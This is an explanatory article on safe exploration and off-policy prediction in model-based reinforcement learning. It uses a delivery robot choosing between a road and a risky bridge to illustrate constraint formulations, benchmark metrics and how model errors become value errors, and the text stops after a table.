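# Safe exploration and off-policy prediction in model-based reinforcement learning

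## Model-based agents and where their data come from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning about making decisions in sequence. An agent (a program, sometimes with a robot body) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of its environment that predicts what each action would lead to, and it uses these predictions to decide what to do.

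This approach has two difficulties. The first is safe exploration: an agent normally has to try an unfamiliar action to find out what it does, and some actions do irreversible damage. The second is off-policy prediction: a model learned from one way of behaving can be wrong about the results of another. It is hard to treat either problem alone because an agent that avoids an action also collects no data about it.

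### States, actions and values

Researchers usually state the decision problem as a Markov decision process. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A state $s$ describes the agent's situation. When the agent takes action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ and returns a reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of what comes next depends only on the current state and action.

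Suppose a robot makes one delivery a day, either by road or over a bridge. The road is always safe and earns a reward of 1. The bridge earns 2 if it holds. If it collapses, the robot is lost and earns nothing that day or afterwards. Each crossing has the same probability $p$ of collapse, regardless of what happened before. This process has two states, *working* and *lost*. From *working*, the road always leads back to *working*, while the bridge leads to *lost* with probability $p$. *Lost* is an absorbing state, which means it leads only to itself, and its reward is 0. In a video game, reaching such a state ends the episode and the player starts again, but the robot cannot restart.

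A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. "Always take the road" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin every morning". To compare policies we need a single number for a whole future of rewards, and the usual choice is the discounted return,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The value of a policy in a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average return it earns from that state onward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the discount factor keeps the sum of rewards finite when the future has no end and puts more weight on early rewards. Discounting by $\gamma$ also amounts to assuming that the process has a probability $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot plans as though each day had a 1% chance of being the last for reasons unrelated to the bridge, which gives it a horizon of about 100 days.

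One more quantity will matter a great deal. The occupancy of a policy measures how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

(Some authors multiply this by $1-\gamma$ so that the numbers add up to one, and Murphy uses a plain average over time.) Value is then the sum over all pairs of occupancy times expected reward. If a working robot always takes the road, the pair (*working*, road) has occupancy 100 and (*working*, bridge) has occupancy 0, so the robot never collects data on taking the bridge while working.

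### The loop

Murphy sets out the model-based agent as pseudocode. For the robot, one pass through it looks like this:

1. The robot acts for a while under its current policy. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a rollout.
2. It stores every step in a memory, the replay buffer, as a record of state, action, reward and next state.
3. A learning algorithm fits the world model to the records, adjusting it until the outcomes that really occurred come out as probable as possible.
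4. The agent uses the model to improve its choices, by running further rollouts inside the model.
5. The robot goes back to work with the improved policy, and the new records join the old ones.

The world model in step 3 is a learned predictor of what follows a given state and action. In *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), its outputs include the next state, the reward and a safety cost, which is a separate number for harm. Most real agents receive camera images and never the full state of the world, so the model, as the paper defines it, builds an internal state from the history of observations and actions and predicts from that.

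Murphy's pseudocode uses the same rollout procedure for steps 1 and 4, changing only whether the real environment or the model supplies the next state. This is a large change for the delivery robot, because a thousand imagined collapses take only a little computation. Moerland and colleagues define a model by its reversible access, meaning that a planner can return to the same imagined state any number of times and try something else, whereas an agent in the real environment has to continue from wherever its last action left it.

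Model-free reinforcement learning omits step 3. *Model-based reinforcement learning* (Janner, 2020) contrasts model-based systems, which use a predictor to answer "what will happen if I do x?", with model-free systems, which learn a way of acting directly. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each real step, it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times its highest estimate for the next state, without ever predicting what that state will be.

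The usual argument for using a model is that the agent needs less experience to learn. Murphy notes that leading model-free methods need millions of frames of an Atari game, equivalent to many days of play, to reach a standard that people reach in minutes, and that OpenAI's controller for a robot hand needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Janner reports that on simulated control tasks a model-based method matched the best model-free ones, often with a tenth of the data. When each real trial carries a risk, needing fewer trials also reduces the risk. But leaving out the model would not solve the robot's problem, because a model-free learner that has never crossed the bridge has no rewards from which to estimate the value of crossing.

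### Planning on the spot and learning from imagination

Agents use their models in step 4 in two main ways. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model every time it acts. It proposes many candidate action sequences, runs each one through the model, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the new state, and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tests one such planner, built on the world model V-JEPA 2.1. The planner predicts five control steps ahead and picks the actions whose predicted states come closest to a target.

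The agent can instead do the work beforehand, by generating many imagined rollouts and training a policy on them as if they were experience. It then just follows the policy when it acts. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built Dreamer 4 this way, and report that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training.

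(Terminology varies here. Moerland and colleagues reserve "model-based reinforcement learning" for methods that store a general policy or value function, so for them an agent that only plans on the spot does not qualify. Murphy's broader usage covers both, and it is the more convenient one for questions of safety, since both kinds of agent act on a model's predictions.)

Neither approach is always better. Decision-time planning is slower, as Murphy points out, but it adapts immediately to a change in the reward or the constraints, because the agent can apply the new objective to the same model. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares the two in tasks that require fast responses and finds that decision-time planning does worse in its classical forms and equally well or better in its modern ones. The choice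 also affects safety. A policy trained in imagination may never use the model after training, yet, as Wang and colleagues observe, it can keep the biases it picked up there. If the model wrongly predicted that the bridge would hold, the policy will keep crossing it, and there will be no prediction to inspect when the agent acts.

### Whose actions fill the buffer

All of this depends on the records in step 2. The policy that produced them is called the behaviour policy, and the policy whose consequences researchers want to predict is the target policy. In the loop above, the behaviour policy is a mixture of the agent's own earlier policies, because the buffer keeps old records. But it can also belong to someone else, as with Dreamer 4, which learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft (about 2,500 hours, according to Murphy) and never interacted with the environment during training.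 Hafner and colleagues justify this restriction by pointing to robots, where running a partly trained agent is often unsafe.

An agent that gathers its own data must choose between using what it knows and finding out more. The simplest way to explore is the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, under which the agent takes the action that currently looks best with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise picks an action at random. If the road looks best and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the robot will cross the bridge on about one day in twenty, because half of its random picks are the road. Such random picks are harmless in a game, but they make the robot cross the bridge at a fixed rate whatever the value of $p$.

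Suppose that the robot takes only the road, for 1,000 days. The most elementary world model is a table of frequencies, which Moerland and colleagues write as

$$\hat T(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s'} n(s,a,s')},$$

where $n(s,a,s')$ counts how often $s'$ followed action $a$ in state $s$. For the road the table gives 1,000/1,000, and the model correctly predicts safe arrival. For the bridge it gives 0/0. Another thousand road trips would leave that entry exactly as it was.

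The table shows the gap as an empty cell, but a neural network fitted to the same records returns a probability for any input. For the bridge, that probability depends on how the network happens to extrapolate from roads. People usually want a network to generalise in this way, since a table becomes impossibly large once the state is a camera image. However, the prediction alone doesn't show whether any data support it.

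For this reason many methods attach an estimate of uncertainty to each prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and more data cannot reduce it. Even if the robot's owners knew that $p$ was exactly 0.05, they could not tell whether the bridge would hold tomorrow. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. If the owners do not know whether $p$ is 0.001 or 0.05, more crossings would reduce their uncertainty. A model can have a lot of one kind and little or none of the other. For example, after many crossings of a rickety bridge, it could estimate $p$ accurately but still be unable to predict whether the bridge would hold on the next crossing.

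An agent can use epistemic uncertainty to identify where its model is unreliable, but this uncertainty is harder to estimate than to define. Moerland and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve to data points and gives a band of likely error around it. With three observations, the curve is badly wrong in the region without data. The band widens there, as it should, but is still not completely correct. With ten observations, the curve mostly matches the truth. The band is therefore a useful warning, but it is estimated from the same few points as the curve.

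### What the road and the bridge are worth

With $p$ known, the robot's problem is a short calculation. Always taking the road earns 1 a day, so its value is

$$V_{\text{road}} = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100.$$

For the bridge, think about a single morning. With probability $1-p$ the robot earns 2 and faces the same situation the next day, discounted by 0.99. With probability $p$ it earns nothing, then or later. Hence

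$$V_{\text{bridge}} = (1-p)\,(2 + 0.99\,V_{\text{bridge}}), \qquad V_{\text{bridge}} = \frac{2(1-p)}{1-0.99(1-p)}.$$

| Chance of collapse per crossing, $p$ | Value of always taking the bridge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 181.8 |
| 0.005 | 133.1 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 |
| 0.05 | 31.9 |

A perfectly safe bridge is worth twice as much as the road, but a bridge that holds 95 times out of 100 is worth less than a third as much as the road, even though its expected reward on any single day is 1.9, compared with 1 for the road. Its value is low because of the robot's occupancies. At $p = 0.05$, the discounted number of crossings is only 16.8, and the robot spends the rest of its 100 discounted days lost.

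Setting the two values equal gives $p = 1/101$, slightly under one per cent, and the bridge is the better choice only when $p$ is below that. The threshold is so low because the robot risks losing 100 to gain 1. A robot that crosses once and then always takes the road gets 2 today and 99 afterwards if the bridge holds, for a total of 101, and nothing if it collapses. Crossing once is therefore worth $101(1-p)$, compared with 100 for staying on the road.

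The threshold also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. For a discount factor $\gamma$, it is $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot should accept a collapse risk of up to 1 in 11, because it gives little weight to the later rewards it would lose. At 0.997, the discount factor that Hafner and colleagues used for Dreamer 4, the limit would be about 1 in 334.

The calculation assumed that $p$ was known, but the robot has never measured it. Its buffer is full of road trips, and its decision depends on whether $p$ is above or below one per cent. How can it learn $p$ safely when it might be lost on any crossing that would supply evidence? And what, if anything, can it infer about the bridge from its records of the road?

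## What safe exploration means

When the robot's owners tell it to explore safely, they might mean that it should keep the total damage small, keep the chance of losing the robot small, or always be able to get back to the depot. These rules permit different behaviour at the bridge, and an agent can satisfy one while badly violating another.

### Being able to get home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) begins with the assumption that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Earlier work had treated this assumption as a technicality, but the efficiency proofs for existing exploration algorithms depended on it. In an ergodic environment, every mistake is eventually reversible. The delivery robot's environment is not ergodic, because the robot cannot leave the *lost* state.

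Their proposal was to restrict the agent to policies that preserve a way back. Suppose that the agent leaves a home state $s_0$ under an exploration policy $\pi_o$, and that its owners recall it at a random time $T$. It then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is some return policy for which

$$E_\beta\big[\Pr(\text{home} \mid P,\ \pi_o \text{ until } T,\ \pi_r \text{ afterwards})\big] \ge \delta.$$

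Here $P$ is the transition function, $\beta$ is the agent's belief (a probability distribution over possible transition functions), and $E_\beta$ is the average over that belief. The left-hand side is therefore the agent's overall probability of getting home, and the owners choose $\delta$.

Suppose the depot is the robot's home and each day has a 1% chance of recall, to match $\gamma = 0.99$. A robot that always crosses the bridge has probability $0.01/(1-0.99(1-p))$ of still working when the recall comes, which is 0.91 at $p = 0.001$ and 0.17 at $p = 0.05$. A robot that crosses once at $p = 0.05$ and then keeps to the road has a probability of 0.95. With $\delta = 0.9$ and $p = 0.05$, crossing once is therefore safe and always crossing is unsafe, although both policies take the same action in the same state. Moldovan and Abbeel gave a similar counterexample to show that a list of forbidden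 states or actions cannot define safety in general, because the number of visits also matters.

Ignorance causes a different difficulty, because averaging over possible environments can make a risky action look safe. For example, a gate might shut behind the robot and, with equal probability, either open at every push or never open. In the average model, each push works with probability 1/2, so a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get home. Its real chance is 1/2, because the pushes all succeed or all fail. Averaging turns epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, so Moldovan and Abbeel define safety over the whole belief.

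Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for all cases would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof encodes 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the goal is to label statements true or false so that every clause in a list has at least one true alternative out of three. In the matching environment, the agent must get past every clause on its way home. It can leave a state only if the corresponding statement is true, and it does not know which statements are true. It has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a method that answers the safety question would also determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

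They therefore replaced the criterion with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. The planner goes back to the average model but adds a correction for each uncertain transition:

$$\sigma^{\beta}_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} E_\beta\!\left[\min\!\left(0,\; P_{s,a,s'} - E_\beta[P_{s,a,s'}]\right)\right].$$

The correction is zero where the agent knows the transition probabilities and negative where it doesn't. With the correction, the average model never overestimates the probability of getting home, so any policy that passes the stricter test also passes the original one. At the gate, the correction is −0.5 per push, which lowers the estimated chance of return from 1 to 0. The true chance is 0.5. The robot will never overestimate its chance of return at such a gate, but it will also refuse gates that its owners might have let it try.

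The planner can now find the best return policy first, by solving an ordinary Markov decision process. It then uses linear programming, with occupancies as the unknowns, to find the best exploration policy that satisfies the limit.

Moldovan and Abbeel tried this on a simulated rover mapping a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. An unconstrained explorer soon got stuck in a crater, and over 15,000 steps it reduced its map's uncertainty (entropy) by 3,214. With $\delta = 0.98$ the reduction was 7,680, and with $\delta = 0.70$ it was 35,975. A limit of 0.98 that relied on the average model alone did as badly as no limit. Caution improved exploration here because a stuck rover gathers very little information. This result depended on the rover measuring slopes from a distance, so it could detect a drop without driving over it, whereas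 the delivery robot has no comparable way to observe $p$.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm with similar guarantees that requires less computation than the earlier approach. It applies to environments in which actions have no random outcomes.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to defining safety as the ability to return, because this rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. Handing over a parcel, for example, is useful but irreversible. The definition can also be too lenient, since a robot that injures a pedestrian and then drives home still satisfies it.

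### Limits on cost

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". They divide the methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores. The criteria below belong to the first group.

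The most common one is a budget for expected cost. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its return while the expected total of its safety costs $c(s,a)$ stays within a budget $d$:

$$E_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say the expected budget is popular because expected cost has the same structure as expected return, so much of the existing theory carries over. If a collapse costs 1 and everything else costs 0, always crossing has an expected cost of 0.09 at $p = 0.001$ and 0.84 at $p = 0.05$. Control engineers consider an expected budget a weak guarantee. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort constraints into three levels, with hard limits at the top, limits that hold with a stated probability in the middle,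 and the expected budget at the bottom, where a system only encourages safety.

Another approach is to limit the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any time during an episode. This is hard to optimise directly, so researchers sometimes limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. That number is never smaller than the probability, so limiting it also limits the probability, but the resulting constraint can be much stricter. Over 100 days of crossing at $p = 0.001$, the robot has a 9.5% chance of being lost, but the expected number of days spent lost is 4.9. A limit of 0.1 on the expected number would rule out this policy, even though its chance of loss is under 10%.

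Limits can also apply separately at every step, and their effect depends on how they are worded. At $p = 0.001$, the robot meets a daily limit of 0.1% on the risk of collapse for as long as it works, but it has a 63% chance of being lost within 1,000 days. If the limit must hold with certainty, the robot may cross only if $p$ is zero. Wachi and colleagues show that step-by-step limits can also express a limit on total cost. The agent tracks its remaining budget, which becomes the limit for the next step.

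Finally, a criterion can depend only on the bad outcomes. The worst-case criterion ranks policies by the lowest return they could produce. García and Fernández repeat an example by Heger in which one policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ but could earn as little as $44 + 2\gamma$, while another always earns $310 + 2\gamma$. The worst-case criterion ranks the second policy higher, which seems worthwhile because it gives up only one unit of expected return. But because the criterion ignores probabilities, it also rules out a bridge with a one-in-a-billion chance of collapse. A milder version is conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes.

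### A scratch and a disaster

Consider two robots that do their jobs equally well. One scratches a doorframe in every episode, at a cost of 1. The other does no damage in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and causes a disaster costing 1,000 in the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 1 per episode, so both meet a budget that limits expected cost to 1. In the table, each harm happens at a single step.

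| Limit | Scratch in every episode | Disaster in 1 episode of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 1 | 1, passes | 1, passes |
| Probability of any cost at most 1% | 100%, fails | 0.1%, passes |
| Probability of a cost of 100 or more at most 0.05% | 0%, passes | 0.1%, fails |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of episodes at most 10 | 1, passes | 100, fails |
| Cost at every step at most 1, with certainty | 1, passes | up to 1,000, fails |

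The second row shows that a limit on probability is not necessarily safer than a limit on the average. It forbids the scratches but permits the disaster, because it does not distinguish between amounts of harm. The limit in the third row permits the scratches and forbids the disaster, but only because whoever set it knew roughly how large and how rare the disaster would be. Conditional value at risk depends on a similar choice. Over the worst 10% of episodes, the average harm from the disaster is 10, which is just within the limit.

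Some researchers penalise the variance of the return instead. A penalty on the variance of the cost would separate these two robots, since the variance is 0 for the robot that causes scratches and 999 for the one that causes disasters. However, a robot that caused a disaster in every episode would also have a variance of 0. Requiring the ability to return home doesn't rule out the second robot either, because at $\delta = 0.99$ it passes even if the disaster destroys it.

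A budget on expected harm can still be the right choice when the harms are small, frequent and roughly interchangeable, like wear on a motor. It is a poor choice for the bridge, unless the owners consider losing a robot as bad as a thousand scratches.

### During learning and afterwards

All of these limits can apply to the finished policy, the learning process, or both. Suppose one robot crosses a bad bridge 50 times, happens to survive, and eventually learns to take the road instead, while another never leaves the road. Their finished policies are identical, but only the first robot took a serious risk during learning.

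When training happens in a simulator, only the finished policy can cause harm. A robot that learns on the job can also cause harm while it learns, and methods differ in whether they guarantee safety during training. Of the algorithms that Wachi and colleagues list for agents that gather their own data under an expected budget, only one has such a guarantee. Nearly all of those that enforce a limit with certainty at every step have one, subject to their assumptions. An agent that learns from recorded data can't cause harm during training because it takes no actions, but its finished policy might still choose an unsafe action once deployed.

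It also matters whether the training algorithm or the trained policy is doing the exploring. An episode is one run of a task from the start to the reset. Across episodes, the training algorithm varies the agent's behaviour and reinforces whatever earns more reward. The random picks of the $\epsilon$-greedy rule work like this, and engineers can remove them by setting $\epsilon$ to zero when training ends. Within an episode, a trained policy may collect information to use later in that episode. For example, a robot might have learned to test the bridge with one wheel before choosing a route. This habit is part of the trained policy, so it persists after training.

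How safe random actions are depends mostly on where the agent is. In a padded test hall, they are close to harmless if the policy is harmless without them. The hall offers less assurance about learned exploration, which can systematically lead the agent into situations that random actions would almost never reach. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, similarly notes that an exploration strategy that follows one coherent plan for a long time may do more harm than random actions if the plan is badly chosen.

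The two kinds of exploration are hard to separate for the delivery robot because it never resets. Each crossing earns a reward and also produces a record that changes later behaviour. Standard training on short episodes scores a policy only within the episode, so it doesn't directly favour accepting a loss in one episode to learn something for the next. An agent that planned over its whole working life could well accept such a loss.

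### Harm from ignorance and harm from the objective

Amodei and colleagues describe exploration as dangerous because the agent takes actions whose consequences it doesn't understand well. A little prior knowledge would often be enough to avoid the danger. In their example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little to see which is safer. Engineers usually hard-code such knowledge. They might program a helicopter to gain height whenever it gets too close to the ground, overriding its learned policy. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but an agent that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways for anyone to list.

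More knowledge does not prevent every accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes that paper's definition of an accident, which covers any system that "produced harmful and unexpected results" when its designer had a different outcome in mind. That includes harm the agent predicts correctly. Suppose the robot knows that $p$ is exactly 0.05 but plans with $\gamma = 0.9$. Always crossing is then worth 13.1 and the road is worth 10, so the robot crosses every morning until the bridge collapses, which happens on the twentieth crossing on average. The robot isn't exploring, and more data would not change its choice. To change it, the owners would have to change the objective or add a constraint.

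Constraints can also be incomplete, because the agent respects only the costs that somebody specified. If the owners assign a cost to losing the robot but forget the people who walk under the bridge, a policy can meet every limit in the table above and still injure someone. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying the right objective elsewhere. They reply that people can teach an agent costs in the same ways that they teach it rewards, and that costs should be easier to reuse, since a rule against striking humans is relevant whatever the robot is building. They call this a conjecture. It is a good argument for keeping cost and reward separate, but it doesn't show how to notice a missing cost.

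In a model-based agent, the hazard can be missing from the model as well as from the reward. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. A model trained to predict delivery times could be accurate without representing pedestrians. The planner could not then take them into account, even if the owners had remembered to penalize injuries.

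### How benchmarks count violations

Amodei and colleagues called for a suite of test environments with many conceptually different pitfalls, because agents trained on a single kind of catastrophe can overfit to it. OpenAI released the best-known response, *Safety Gym*, in November 2019. It contains 18 environments for testing safe exploration and 9 for debugging task performance alone. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the typical task, in which a simulated robot (Point, Car or Doggo) moves around a plane towards a goal and has to avoid unsafe areas. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

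Ray and colleagues, who built the suite, recommend three measurements:

- the reward that the final policy earns
- whether the final policy meets its cost limit
- the cost rate, which is the average cost over the whole of training

The cost rate is meant to measure safety during learning. It is a form of regret that counts everything the agent did, including early mistakes that a test of the final policy would miss.

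Ray and colleagues were surprised by their main experimental finding, that Constrained Policy Optimization, a method designed for constraints, did poorly compared with a simpler approach that adds a penalty for cost to the reward and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. They also ran algorithms with no constraints, to check that doing the task well didn't automatically produce safe behaviour. An adjustable penalty is a problem in real-world use, though not in a simulator, because the agent must incur costs before the penalty can respond to them.

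According to *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), Safety Gym soon became one of the most popular benchmarks in the field. The paper also lists Bullet Safety Gym, a variant with more robots and tasks, and Safe Control Gym, which offers classical control problems. Ji, Zhang and colleagues followed with a unified benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which is cited by *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark designed for speed. The available software also shapes what researchers measure. Wachi and colleagues found in 2024 that the algorithms in widely used open-source libraries mostly address limits on total cost over an episode, either on average or with certainty.

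Safety Gym's cost rate is an average over training, so it cannot distinguish many minor accidents from a few disasters. If a disaster is weighted 1,000 times as heavily as a scratch, 10,000 scratches in 10,000 training episodes give the same cost rate as 10 disasters. Tests of the final policy can also miss rare disasters. A policy that causes a disaster once in 1,000 episodes on average has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-episode test without one.

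The suite also resets after every episode, so an agent that does something terrible receives a cost and then a new layout, whereas the delivery robot would be lost for good. The cost rate also leaves out any hazard to which the designers assigned no cost. A low cost rate is therefore decent evidence that an agent avoids frequent, known and survivable mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it would be safe on a single crossing that could destroy it.

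## On-policy and off-policy prediction

We can predict what a risky policy would do, without running it, from records of a safer one. Suppose the delivery robot took the road on 995 of 1,000 recorded days and crossed the bridge on the other 5, and the bridge held each time. The observed frequency of collapse is 0/5, so a model built from these frequencies gives the policy of always crossing a value of 200. If the chance of collapse $p$ is really 0.05, the policy's true value is 31.9. The records can't rule this out, because five crossings in a row would succeed with probability $0.95^5$, or 77%, even at that risk.

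### Definitions

Let $\pi_b$ be the behaviour policy and $\pi$ the target policy. The task is to use the data to estimate a consequence of following $\pi$ in the same environment, such as its value, its expected cost or the chance that the robot is lost by day 100. This is on-policy prediction if $\pi = \pi_b$ and off-policy prediction otherwise. Researchers also call the latter off-policy evaluation when the estimated quantity is a value.

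The owners' question about always crossing is off-policy. The on-policy question is what would happen if the robot carried on as before, crossing at random on 0.5% of days. The model with $\hat p = 0$ values that policy at 100.5, and its true value at $p = 0.05$ is 98.0. The model's error is therefore 2.5 for the policy that produced the data and 168.1 for the policy the owners are considering. A change of policy does not always increase the error, though. "Always take the road" also differs from the behaviour policy, but the model correctly values it at exactly 100.

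If the recorded state includes every relevant cause, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ does not depend on which policy chose $a$, so a perfect model would predict correctly for every policy. The policy matters in practice because learned models have errors, and the training data influence where those errors are. Let $\bar d^\pi = (1-\gamma)\,d^\pi$ be the occupancy rescaled to sum to one. Training keeps the model's average error small over roughly $\bar d^{\pi_b}$, while a prediction about $\pi$ depends on the errors over $\bar d^{\pi}$. These distributions are the same on-policy, but off-policy the prediction can depend heavily on state-action pairs that had almost no weight in training.

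An agent that keeps improving its policy is doing off-policy prediction nearly all the time, because its replay buffer holds data from older policies. Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023), in *Live in the Moment*, measured the effect in simulated running and hopping robots. They trained a standard model-based agent and found that its model had a higher error on 1,000 fresh samples from the current policy than on fresh samples from all its policies so far. To check whether the model just needed more training to fit recent data, they froze the buffer at several points and trained the model until it converged. Its error on newly collected data did not clearly fall.

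### Similar-sounding problems

"Off-policy" also describes a class of learning algorithms. Q-learning belongs to this class because it learns about the action it currently estimates to be best, regardless of which action the agent took. This label describes the update rule and doesn't determine how hard the prediction problem is. For example, an agent that trains only on imagined rollouts of its current policy has an on-policy learning algorithm, even if its model was learned from records of earlier policies. Janner describes this as a trade-off. The model can generate samples of the current policy from any state, so the algorithm no longer has to learn from an old policy's actions, but the agent takes on the model's bias. The size of that bias depends on how well the model generalises to the states that the current policy visits.

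Off-policy prediction differs from prediction after a change in the environment because $T$ stays fixed. If a flood weakens the bridge and $p$ rises from 0.001 to 0.05, $T$ itself has changed, and the robot's predictions will be wrong even if it keeps its old policy. The owners then need newer records, whereas to predict the results of a new policy they need records of other actions, which can be old.

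Off-policy error also differs from ordinary test error. Engineers normally test a model by fitting it to part of the data and measuring its error on the rest. If the owners hold back 200 of their 1,000 days at random, the test set will contain one crossing on average. None of the five crossings failed, so the model will almost certainly predict every held-out day perfectly. A larger test set would not help much. The transition error of a prediction is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, which is 0 for the road and 0.05 for the bridge. Over unlimited further days under the same behaviour policy, while the robot is working, the average transition error would be $0.005 \times 0.05 = 0.00025$. That looks excellent, and it correctly measures on-policy accuracy.

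*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) trained models for five simulated control tasks on data that deliberately under-represented regions with sharp dynamics, such as contact with the ground or joints at their limits, and tested them on points spread evenly over all states and actions. For a swinging pendulum, a model fitted in the standard way had an average error of 0.055 overall and 0.178, more than three times as much, in the under-represented regions. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the figures were 0.232 and 0.235. Missing data may not explain all of the difference in the pendulum task, because sharp dynamics are also harder to learn.

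### An exact formula for the value error

How does a small error in a model become a large error in a value? There is an exact answer, usually called the simulation lemma. Let $\hat T$ and $\hat r$ be the model's transition probabilities and expected rewards, $r(s,a)$ the true expected reward, and $\hat V^\pi$ the value of the target policy inside the model. Define the one-step error of the model as

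$$\delta(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[\hat T(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, \hat V^\pi(s').$$

The first two terms give the reward error. The sum gives the transition error, weighting the model's error in each next state's probability by the value the model assigns to that state.

The derivation takes three steps. A value equals the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, and this holds both in the model and in reality:

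$$\hat V^\pi(s) = E_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V^\pi(s')\Big],$$

$$V^\pi(s) = E_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

Now subtract the second equation from the first, and add and subtract the term $\gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V^\pi(s')$, which mixes real transitions with the model's values. This gives

$$\hat V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s) = E_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\delta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\big(\hat V^\pi(s') - V^\pi(s')\big)\Big].$$

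So the gap today is today's one-step error plus the discounted gap tomorrow, where the real environment determines tomorrow's state. Finally, replace tomorrow's gap by the same expression, then the next day's, and so on. The one-step errors add up along the path that the target policy would really take:

$$\hat V^\pi(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\delta(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, E_{(s,a)\sim \bar d^\pi}\big[\delta(s,a)\big].$$

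This is an equality, and it does not involve the behaviour policy. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states it in nearly this form, and Dann and colleagues derive several of their guarantees from it.

The formula weights transition errors by value, so it also shows which errors are harmless. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A model that ignores the static predicts the next camera image badly, but its values can be exactly right because the next states it confuses all have the same value. For the delivery robot, a mistake about passing traffic may not affect the predicted value, whereas confusing *working* with *lost* adds an error of up to 200.

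### Where the 168.1 comes from

Let the target policy be "always take the bridge", with $p = 0.05$ in reality and $\hat p = 0$ in the model. The robot has no records of being lost, so assume that the owners have specified in the model what happens in that state, which gives $\hat V(\textit{lost}) = 0$. The model's value for *working* is 200.

The true expected reward of a crossing is 1.9 and the model predicts 2, so the reward error is 0.1. The model also assigns 0.05 too much probability to *working*, which is worth 200, and 0.05 too little to *lost*, which is worth 0. This adds $0.99 \times 0.05 \times 200 = 9.9$, so the one-step error is 10.0 per crossing. In reality the robot makes $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.95) = 16.8$ discounted crossings before it is lost, and the model makes no errors after that.

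| Source of error | Per crossing | Discounted crossings | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Transitions | 9.9 | 16.8 | 166.4 |
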